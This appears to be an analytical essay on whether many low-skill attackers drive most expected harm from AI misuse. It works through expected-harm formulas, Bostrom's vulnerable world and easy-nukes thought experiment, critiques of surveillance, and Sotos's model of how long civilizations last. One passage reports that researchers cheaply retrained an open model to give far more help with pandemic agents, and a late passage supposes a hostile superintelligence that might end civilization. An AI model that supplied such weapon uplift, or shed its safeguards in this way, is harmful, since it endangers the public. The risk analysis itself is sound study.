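# Many low-resource attackers as the main source of expected harm from AI misuse

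## The claim that many weak attackers drive the risk

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or to prepare a weapon. One argument is that the greatest danger comes from the very large number of people with little skill, money or organisation. A few of them would kill on a mass scale if it became easy, and AI may make it easy. States and well-funded terrorist groups are far more capable, but they are few, and most have reasons to hold back.

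The argument matters for how companies release their models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of releasing the same model, including open weights (which anyone can download and modify), a service open to the public, and access for trusted users only. The deciding factor, in their view, is whether safeguards keep the model away from the kinds of attacker who account for most of the expected harm. Vetting customers should stop many amateurs but would do much less against a state able to steal the model.

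### Terms and a formula

A *low-resource actor* is a person or small group with little relevant expertise or money and no backing from a state or large organisation. The exact cutoff is a matter of choice. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets it at an individual with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field, and counts a "misuse attempt" only when such a person spends more than two weeks on it. An *attacker tier* is a class of attackers grouped by skill, money and organisation, from novices up to states. Anterola and colleagues use five tiers for cyberattacks, from low-skill, high-volume attackers up to operators at the level of a nation-state.

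*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI rather than other available means, such as search engines, textbooks and knowledgeable friends. An AI system that only repeats what these sources offer provides no uplift. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate the risk with and without the system and take the difference.

A *mass-casualty attack* is an attack meant to kill many people, but authors disagree widely about how many counts as "many". California's AI safety law SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (Holm, 2017) follows a convention that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million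 people today.

*Expected harm* is the average harm per year, taking into account both how likely attacks are and how bad they would be. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack as a product:

E = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success. For the argument about weak attackers it helps to split the number of attempts further:

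N = n × q

where n is the number of people able to mount an attack and q is each one's yearly chance of trying. A thought experiment by Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, shows why both are needed. Torres imagines a world full of species-destroying technologies whose inhabitants almost never resort to violence, and another with a single such technology and a warlike population. The peaceable world is the safer one, for all its weapons. Its n is enormous and its q is close to zero.

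AI could change any of these quantities. In their cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attempts and, for the three lower tiers, the chance of success, but they hold the harm per success fixed. The boundary between n and P is also blurry, because ability comes in degrees. Clymer and colleagues handle this with two curves. One gives a novice's chance of success as a function of the time spent on the attempt, and the other shows how long novices are willing to spend. A helpful AI system shortens the time needed for a given chance of success, which brings the project within reach of less patient people. Safeguards lengthen that time again.

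An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate expected harm. Suppose 1,000 experts could mount an attack and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of trying in a given year. That makes one attempt per decade. If one attempt in five succeeds and a success kills 10,000 people, the experts account for 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year. Suppose there are also 10,000 amateurs, each as likely to try as an expert, which makes one attempt a year. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a success kills 1,000 people, the amateurs account for 1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year.

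Now suppose an AI system puts an attack within reach of a million amateurs and raises their chance of success to one in a hundred. If they make 100 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, they account for 100 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. Their share of the total depends on the experts, who may use the system too. Suppose it also doubles the experts' chance of success and makes each of their successes five times as deadly.

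| | Experts: expected deaths a year | Amateurs: expected deaths a year | Amateurs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| AI helps amateurs only | 200 | 1,000 | 83% |
| AI helps both | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |

The averages don't show how differently the deaths would be spread over time. With AI, the amateurs would kill 1,000 people about once a year, and everybody would know about it. The unaided experts would succeed only about once in fifty years, so several decades could pass without a successful attack even though their expected toll is 200 deaths a year.

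### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small fraction of people want to kill on a mass scale.
2. What stops them now is mainly lack of ability.
3. AI gives that ability to many of them.
4. Some of them would use it and succeed.
5. One success could be catastrophic.

Conclusion: expected harm rises with the number of people newly able to act, and low-resource actors come to account for most of it.

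Holm, a bioethicist, reconstructed a close variant of this argument from the literature on bioterrorism. It says that there are evil people bent on mass destruction, and that "Technology X" makes it easier, cheaper and less conspicuous for them to produce a dangerous pathogen, so they will probably use it. Holm deliberately left the technology unnamed, complaining that writers had recycled the argument for one technology after another since the 1970s. Holm accepted that such people exist but doubted the claims about what the technology does and the step from "easier" to "likely".

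The formula also requires an estimate of how many such people there are, which is hard to infer from the fact that some exist. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this point in a debate with the astronomer Martin Rees, which Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. Pinker argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that this small number must be multiplied by the fraction who also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen. The argument about AI is in effect a reply that if a machine can supply the knowledge and some of the skill, that fraction grows towards one and only the rarity of the motive is left as protection. But discipline is harder to supply. If people who want to kill on a mass scale fail mostly because they cannot sustain a long project, then the premise that they lack only ability is wrong, or holds only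 if "ability" includes discipline.

In 2017, Holm harshly criticized the figure of the garage biohacker, who in the literature carries out every stage of a biological attack alone at home, without falling ill or being noticed. Holm called these powers to some extent mythical because they ignored the laboratory work involved. The criticism predates the use of language models for help, so it does not settle what AI adds. But it identifies the right standard, which is whether an amateur can get through all the stages. Help with one stage may leave the chance of success nearly unchanged.

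Success also depends on more than competence. Pinker thinks mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to make complex plots fail. AI advice might reduce incompetence, and an attacker who needs no accomplices runs no risk of one defecting. Attackers would still face surveillance, and consulting a commercial AI service may even expose them to more of it.

Holm's most interesting objection is that a large successful attack would provoke enough regulation and surveillance to make further attacks much harder. The product N × P × h, with fixed values, leaves this out. In the example above, no government would let amateurs go on killing 1,000 people every year. Holm concluded that a truly catastrophic attack would have to come before any major but lesser one had put governments on guard, which is possible but not very likely. The objection is stronger against predictions of extinction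 than against the fear of a single attack that kills a million people, because the crackdown would come too late for those victims. Rees similarly answered Pinker that even one success is too many if the damage cascades around the world.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing weak attackers often merge three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that the number of attackers matters. Doubling the number of attackers doubles expected harm if everything else stays fixed, so the only dispute is whether it does stay fixed as more people become able to act.

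The claim that low-resource actors account for most of the harm is much stronger, because it compares them with other attackers. None of the five premises is about experts, organised groups or states. All five could be true even if those attackers did most of the damage, as in the bottom row of the table. The conclusion also needs a premise about what well-resourced attackers would do with the same tools. Models that estimate harm separately for each tier of attacker are attempts to supply that premise.

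The remaining claim is that AI changes the share of harm that low-resource actors cause. This depends on relative uplift, or how much AI helps them compared with other actors. If AI multiplied the expected harm from every tier by ten, total harm would rise tenfold but each tier's share would stay the same. In the bottom row, the amateurs' share rises from 0.5 to 33 percent because AI helps them more than it helps the experts, but they still account for a minority of the harm. A person can therefore accept that the number of attackers matters and that AI shifts the balance towards amateurs, and still worry more about powerful actors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes roughly this position in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He fears mass killing by disturbed loners with AI help but considers the use of AI to seize power, probably by larger actors, a substantially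 greater worry.

### From Bill Joy to the AI companies

The idea that technology "democratizes" destruction is much older than current AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made an influential case for it in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that individuals and small groups could abuse them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also argued that a weak attacker could do disproportionate harm because an engineered organism or a self-copying machine multiplies, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the formula,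 self-replication means that h no longer depends on the attacker's resources.

Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, began writing about the same hazards in 2002. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006) summarised a lecture that year in which he warned that a global village would have its "global village idiots" and that, given such power, "just one could be too many". He thought governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, would always hesitate to release a biological weapon because nobody can predict where it will spread. He most feared a deranged loner who did not care who became infected.

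Rees also bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400. They postponed settling it when it fell due because they could not rule out a laboratory origin for Covid-19, and it was still open in December 2024 (Ridley 2024). Whoever wins, the bet is weak evidence about malicious amateurs, because an accident in a professional laboratory would also win it for Rees.

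Krepinevich (2011), a defence analyst, used the phrase in *Get Ready for the Democratization of Destruction* to describe the growing destructive power that advances in biotechnology and computing give to small groups. A prompt rebuttal in The National Interest, *Three Arguments Against the Democratization of Destruction*, pointed out that people had predicted this revolution at the start of the nuclear age and again after September 11, while wars between states had become rarer. On this view, anyone who predicts it again should explain why the earlier predictions failed and what is different now. That is fair, but the frequency of wars is weak evidence about what a lone attacker could do with a new tool.

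In *The Future of Violence*, the legal scholars Wittes and Blum (2015) treated the idea as a problem of government. They described how "technologies of mass empowerment", chiefly networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, create a world of "many-to-many threats" in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. They were as concerned about legitimacy as about casualties, because citizens give up some liberty to the state in return for protection, and that bargain looks poor if the state can no longer protect them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later reduced the idea to its basic logic by asking what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

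Most of these earlier attackers were not low-resource actors in the present sense. Rees's loner has "biotech expertise", and according to a review from American University, one of the fictional scenarios in Wittes and Blum's book involves a molecular biology student working in a university laboratory. Joy and Rees expected technology to remove the need for big facilities and rare materials, but attackers still needed knowledge, which kept the number of potential attackers small. The new claim about AI is that it may remove this barrier too.

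AI companies have built that concern into their safety policies. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for such weapons, one for significant harm and one for severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that both levels concern help to "low- to medium-resourced actors". These categories are wider than Clymer and colleagues' novice with less than $30,000, and a science graduate may already have filled the hardest gaps in knowledge.

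For cyberattacks, by contrast, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds that Anterola and colleagues reproduce do not specify a class of attacker. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, whoever carries them out.

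## The easy nukes thought experiment

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if it had been physically possible to build one without these materials. The thought experiment removes nearly every practical obstacle to mass destruction but leaves human motives unchanged.

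### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's fictional version, Szilard also realises that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, make a nuclear bomb.

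The hypothetical Szilard first tries secrecy, asking the physicists most likely to make the same discovery not to publish, as the real Szilard did. If he gives no reason, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and soon an inventive science student can reach the insight that required a genius in 1933.

Szilard then warns President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein's help. The real US government responded to their letter by trying to build the bomb. In the story it might instead ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, without telling the public why. Universities close their physics departments. Some of the expelled students and professors correctly guess the reason. A few tell their colleagues to show off what they know, and somebody publishes the secret to protest the ban. Spies take it abroad, if foreign physicists have not already discovered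 it.

The remaining option is to seize the materials, which governments would probably find the will to do only after several cities had been destroyed. Metal is too useful to give up, a ban on glass would leave shards all over the landscape, and people would hide their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to "see what would happen" would go on destroying cities. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. The authorities use police raids and paid informers, and execute anyone they find with the forbidden materials. In the worse ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. The survivors would still remember the method, or later physicists would rediscover it.

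Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no non-state group is known to have had one. In the formula N = n × q, easy nukes would raise n, the number of actors able to attack, from nine governments to almost everybody. Disaster would follow even if q, each person's chance of trying, stayed tiny.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

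- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

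"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which is more than 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom points out that 15 percent is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. A technology that let amateurs kill a million people a year would fall well short of this threshold but would dominate most estimates of expected harm.

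A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In another kind of vulnerability, which Bostrom calls "safe first strike", a few states could destroy their rivals without suffering retaliation, and mutual fear pushes ordinary leaders into attacking. The motive is common in that case but hardly anyone has the capability, whereas easy nukes would give many people the capability when few have the motive. Bostrom does not say which is more likely, so the paper cannot be cited as showing that weak attackers are the main danger.

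The apocalyptic residual also includes people who are not *omnicidal*, that is, who do not want to kill all of humanity. The extortionists in the story each destroy one city for private reasons, and their uncoordinated attacks add up to devastation. The size of the residual depends on the weapon, since presumably fewer people would want to release a pathogen that could kill billions, which would gain an extortionist little.

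### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom varies the story to show that a technology can be harder to use and still qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability, as long as each successful attack does more damage.

| Scenario | What an attack takes | What one success does | Successes needed for devastation | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, in an afternoon at the kitchen sink | Destroys a city | Hundreds | Yes |
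| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Sets off one bulky bomb of a few kilotons | A great many | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Kills billions | One | Yes |

Even if nukes were very easy to make, one person still could not devastate civilization, because taking hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. The scenario requires hundreds of people who each destroy at least one city. Even that may be too few to reach the threshold by deaths alone. If each bomb killed a million people on average, it would take more than 1,200 bombs. But the economic collapse would probably come sooner.

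The two moderately easy scenarios require the same team and year of work, and differ only in h, the harm per success. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape the small bombs, but he expects the pathogen would end civilization within a few years, because a single group would be enough and suitable groups have existed. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

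### How many people would do it

Bostrom says that the existence of hundreds of willing bombers "almost follows from the law of large numbers". This is the theorem that when many independent trials each have the same chance of an outcome, the share with that outcome settles close to that chance. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to blow up a city, the number who wanted to would very probably be close to 8,000.

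The theorem does not specify how large the chance is, however. Bostrom adds the assumption that any randomly selected person has a "small but appreciable" chance of wanting this kind of destruction, whether the motive is hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He later writes that it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. He does not cite a study for this figure or derive it.

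In the "very easy nukes" scenario, the guess at how many people would be willing to bomb a city could be ten times too high without undermining the argument. At one in ten million, there would still be 800 willing bombers. A guess a hundred times too high would be a problem, because one in a hundred million is only 80 people, and civilization might well survive their attacks. Bostrom also assumes that every willing bomber succeeds in destroying a city. If nine in ten gave up, accidentally blew themselves up at home or were reported by someone they confided in, most of that tenfold margin would be gone.

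The figure is less useful for bio-doom, where the attackers have to work as a team. A count of willing individuals doesn't show how often five of them find each other and keep going for a year. Bostrom does have the record of groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which is better evidence than the guess, though it concerns organisations with far more than five members.

His closest evidence about lone individuals is a footnote's analogy to malicious hackers, who have already shown some of the same motives, including extortion, ideology and curiosity. Anonymous extortionists have disabled city services. But he concedes that the people willing to use nuclear weapons are "surely" far fewer than those willing to hack. He also expects imitation, since everybody would know after the first attack that a person could destroy a city. That would raise q and violate the independence assumption in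 the simple form of the theorem.

The thought experiment supports a conditional claim that if mass destruction became that easy, rare motives would be enough to cause it. It leaves open how rare those motives are and whether any real technology could make mass destruction that easy. It is not meant to prove the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom calls the truth of that hypothesis an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

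### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every attacker afterwards, because the apocalyptic residual would accept severe consequences for themselves. Censorship fails when other people can rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work well for plutonium but very poorly for a common material like glass. When one willing group is enough to cause a catastrophe, changing people's motives helps only if the change reaches every such group.

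Bostrom's remaining option is *preventive policing*, in which a state monitors its citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can dispatch the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

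The system would also have to exist before anyone knew it was needed, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react. Where a single attack could kill billions, every country would need such a system, so Bostrom wants global governance strong enough to compel reluctant countries. He admits that even a system on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

He does not recommend all this. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other considerations could outweigh it, and he says almost nothing about their disadvantages. For the near term, he suggests much milder measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else.

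### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied within days of Bostrom's draft appearing in November 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) accepts that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable, but notes that many people in technology do claim it is becoming more vulnerable. He had not yet seen a data series showing small groups doing more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers.

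Bostrom quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whom he thanks for comments on the paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But assault rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

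*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates Hanson's complaint. It gives a progression in which one person could harm 5 people with a rock, 100 with a bomb a few centuries ago and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. But nobody in 1945 could do that alone. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and the "one person" is only the last person involved in that effort. One of Hanson's readers fairly objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to develop. This objection applies more to AI than to bombs, because a company can spend billions on training a model that its users then rent for a few dollars.

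The absence of a trend would also be poor protection against a sudden discovery. In the story, a graph of the damage done by small groups would have looked flat until the discovery was made. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training, recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off", speaking as an expert in explosives. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap and immensely destructive technologies that are almost impossible to govern. He argues that such recipes could exist even though nobody has stumbled on one, because chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible and people who understand the science can go straight to the dangerous part.

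To show how a civilization could miss the danger, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there. Once the inhabitants understand enough chemistry, they could set the deserts alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the magnesium would go on burning in the carbon dioxide. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example only needs to be possible. It shows that a civilization without past disasters is not necessarily safe, though it cannot show that our own planet has a similar hidden hazard. Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense.

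Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that vulnerability comes in degrees, so "true or false" is the wrong question. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction "plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost". This describes what people worry about better than the urn does. It is also a claim about a trend, so Hanson's request for data applies to it. Meeting that request would take a data series, but Nielsen offers three informed judgements.

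### Objections to the surveillance remedy

Hanson also complains that the argument lacks balance. The literature on governance describes both harms and benefits, and he thinks anyone looking for new advantages of strong government should look for new disadvantages too. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. People can invent unlikely but terrible scenarios on both sides, and nobody has a good way to weigh them against each other. Bostrom's disclaimers partly answer this, since he claims only to have added one consideration. But the weight of that consideration depends on an unknown probability, so it doesn't much help a government decide what to build.

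Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* observes that states carried out the deliberate killings that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state would have to suppress dissent to survive, and Tabarrok thinks the suppression could itself become a catastrophe. One reader objected that Bostrom insists on continuous surveillance in every country only for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. That reading is correct, but Tabarrok's worry remains because Bostrom also wants the capacity for this surveillance in place before any such pathogen appears.

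Tabarrok would rather rely on technological antidotes. Cheap and effective vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat a biological attack without anybody wearing a camera, and faster progress would shorten the time between a danger and its remedy. This works if every dangerous technology has an antidote that arrives in time. Nielsen doubts that antidotes will arrive in time. Starting a fire is much easier than making a city fireproof, and defences often require a whole society to change its habits and buildings, which happens only as fast as its institutions can act.

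In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes that the apocalyptic residual is fixed. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises many of the people living under it, so surveillance meant to contain the residual could enlarge it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. His argument holds if devastation requires hundreds of attackers, because a larger residual then makes it more likely. The size of the residual matters less if one group is enough, which is partly why Bostrom expects that even halving it would reduce the risk only slightly. Ćirković replies that a smaller residual would still give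 humanity more time.

Nielsen considers the Panopticon a last resort, for a world in which the hypothesis is very probably true and the catastrophe is close, but he does not reject all surveillance. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, and that the harm so far has been surprisingly small. He would like to see "provably beneficial surveillance", in which encryption and institutional design limit what the watchers can do, so that people don't have to rely on the goodwill of officials. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences while the data stay encrypted. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a full system like this. His example also depends on attackers having to go through a checkpoint, such as a DNA supplier, and there is no such checkpoint for easy nukes.

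### How far AI help resembles easy nukes

AI advice spreads knowledge, as Szilard's discovery did, and it can be hard to contain for similar reasons, at least once a company has published a model's weights. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents. But Szilard's bomb was also easy to make because everybody already owned the materials and could put them together quickly and without practice.

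Nuclear weapons show how much requirements other than knowledge matter. In the 1970s the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that the published interview prompted at least two people to work out plausible do-it-yourself designs. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because fissile material is hard to get. An AI system that gave millions of people the same knowledge would not make the material easier to get.

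Biology is a more worrying case because organisms multiply, as Joy pointed out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that step-by-step AI guidance could give malevolent individuals access to what "once required specialized knowledge and resources". Guidance can replace some of the knowledge, but it is a poorer substitute for the resources and for *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey.

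*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if AI assistants gave the required skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk would rise by orders of magnitude too. That holds only if everything else stays fixed, and someone with an excellent adviser but no laboratory or hands-on experience is unlikely to match an expert's chance of success.

These obstacles may not last. Nielsen's scenario of a cultist who orders a pathogen assumes a future superintelligent system that can run experiments and act in the physical world. If machines did the laboratory work, the attacker's clumsiness would no longer be an obstacle. Nielsen also reports that the biologists he talks to disagree sharply about when, or whether, AI will be able to design viruses from scratch.

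For AI that only gives advice, the closest match among Bostrom's scenarios is a moderately easy one, in which a small, semi-skilled team still has to work for a year. This fits poorly with the claim that low-resource attackers account for most of the harm. If each success does limited damage, as with the small bombs, Bostrom expects the threat to grow substantially from well-resourced terrorist organisations, which are not low-resource actors. If one success could kill billions, a single competent group would be enough, and the number of amateurs would hardly matter. The scenario with many lone attackers who each destroy a city is very easy nukes, which require no skill, rare material or patience.

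A year of work also gives other people time to notice. Bostrom says the case for surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether the police can tell them apart from innocent activity. He expects that some black balls would require special equipment and expertise at first, perhaps for several years, and that carefully vetting the small number of specialists could make a real difference during that time. An AI system that taught the specialists' skills to outsiders would shorten that period.

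## How risk grows with the number of people able to act

If each of n people has a yearly chance q of attempting an attack, the expected number of attempts per year is n × q, and doubling n doubles it. The chance that at least one person attacks levels off as n grows, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Which measure matters more depends on whether civilization survives the first attack.

### The chance of at least one attack

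Each person has a chance of 1 − q of doing nothing in a given year. If the n people decide independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them attacks is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

For two people this comes to 2q − q². Adding their chances gives 2q, which double-counts the years in which both attack, and subtracting q² corrects for this. When nq is far below 1, such overlaps are rare and the formula is very close to nq. When nq is well above 1, nearly every year already has an attack, so extra people mostly add attacks to years that already have one, and the chance of at least one attack levels off near 100 percent.

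Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a planet of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a "doomsday button" that would destroy everything. Each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it. The chance that somebody does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. Other numbers of people give these results:

| People with a button | Expected presses per decade (nq) | Chance of at least one press |
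|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

Going from 5 people to 50 makes doom eight times as likely. Going from 500 to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point.

Only the last column matters for doomsday buttons, because a second press adds no deaths. When each attack kills a thousand people, every attack adds to the toll, so the middle column is the relevant one. The levelling off therefore applies to civilization-ending attacks, while expected harm from the smaller ones keeps rising in proportion to n until potential victims start to run out or governments respond.

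Torres's 500 people press the button by accident. Torres suggests that error could become a greater threat than terror if such technologies spread, and sees no apparent connection between good character and avoiding mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) apply similar reasoning to altruists who each decide alone whether to do something that affects everyone. Only one of them has to judge the action too favourably for it to happen, so it happens more often than is good for the group. The arithmetic is the same for accidents, misjudgements and malice, but q differs. One percent per decade may be a fair guess for careless slips, though it would be an extraordinarily high guess for the share of people who would deliberately destroy the world.

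### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilization lasts once its members can engineer plagues. The model in Sotos (2019), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, has only two parameters: the number of people able to end civilization, and each one's yearly chance of doing it. The chance of surviving one year is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of surviving y years is

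(1 − q)^(ny)

The median time to disaster is the value of y at which this chance has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives ny × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.5). For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

median time ≈ 0.7 / (nq)

Sotos estimated n, the number of people able to act, by counting about 180,000 people who had written or co-written at least five scientific articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each person's chance of ending civilization in a given year, q, is one in ten million, nq is 0.018 and the median time until civilization ends is about 39 years. If q is one in a billion, the median is about 3,900 years. Only the shorter time would justify an emergency, but the difference comes entirely from q, for which Sotos has no count.

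He was interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilizations when the universe has had so much time and space to produce them. Half of the surviving civilizations die out in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10^24 is left. That would leave almost none to detect, even if the median lifetime were thousands of years.

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already proposed a similar answer, arguing that every species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and will destroy itself when some individual designs an omnicidal pathogen. Cooper's estimate of about 8,000 years is not directly comparable to Sotos's 39, because the two models time different events. Cooper's figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, and the 8,000 years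 run until fewer than 4,000 people are left alive. In Sotos's model, the first attack destroys the civilization, so 1,000 attacks a year would give a median time of about six hours. The results differ because the models rest on opposite assumptions about h, the harm done by one success.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applied the model to AI. If 3,000 people are able to end civilization and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, the median time until it ends is 231 years, and one more person shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more person shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concluded that a hostile superintelligence would add little risk to a world in which many humans could already end civilization. He thought the nearer danger was "savant" software, which is superhuman in only one or a few domains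 but could give many more people an expert's knowledge of viruses. This was an early version of the claim that AI is dangerous because it increases the number of people able to act.

The shrinking losses are a little misleading, though. The 30,001st person adds the same one-in-a-million yearly risk as the 3,001st, and the loss of time is smaller only because less time remains to lose.

### Unequal people and an unknown average

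Sotos assumes that everybody has the same annual chance q of ending civilization. This is plainly false, but it is easy to correct by replacing nq with the sum of everybody's individual chances. A person with k times the usual chance then counts as k people, as long as nobody's chance is above about 10 percent a year. A superintelligence with a 5 percent annual chance would count as 50,000 people at one in a million each. Adding it to a world where 3,000 people have the ability would cut the median time to the end of civilization from 231 years to about 13. Sotos's dismissal of superintelligence is therefore justified only if tens of thousands of people already have the ability.

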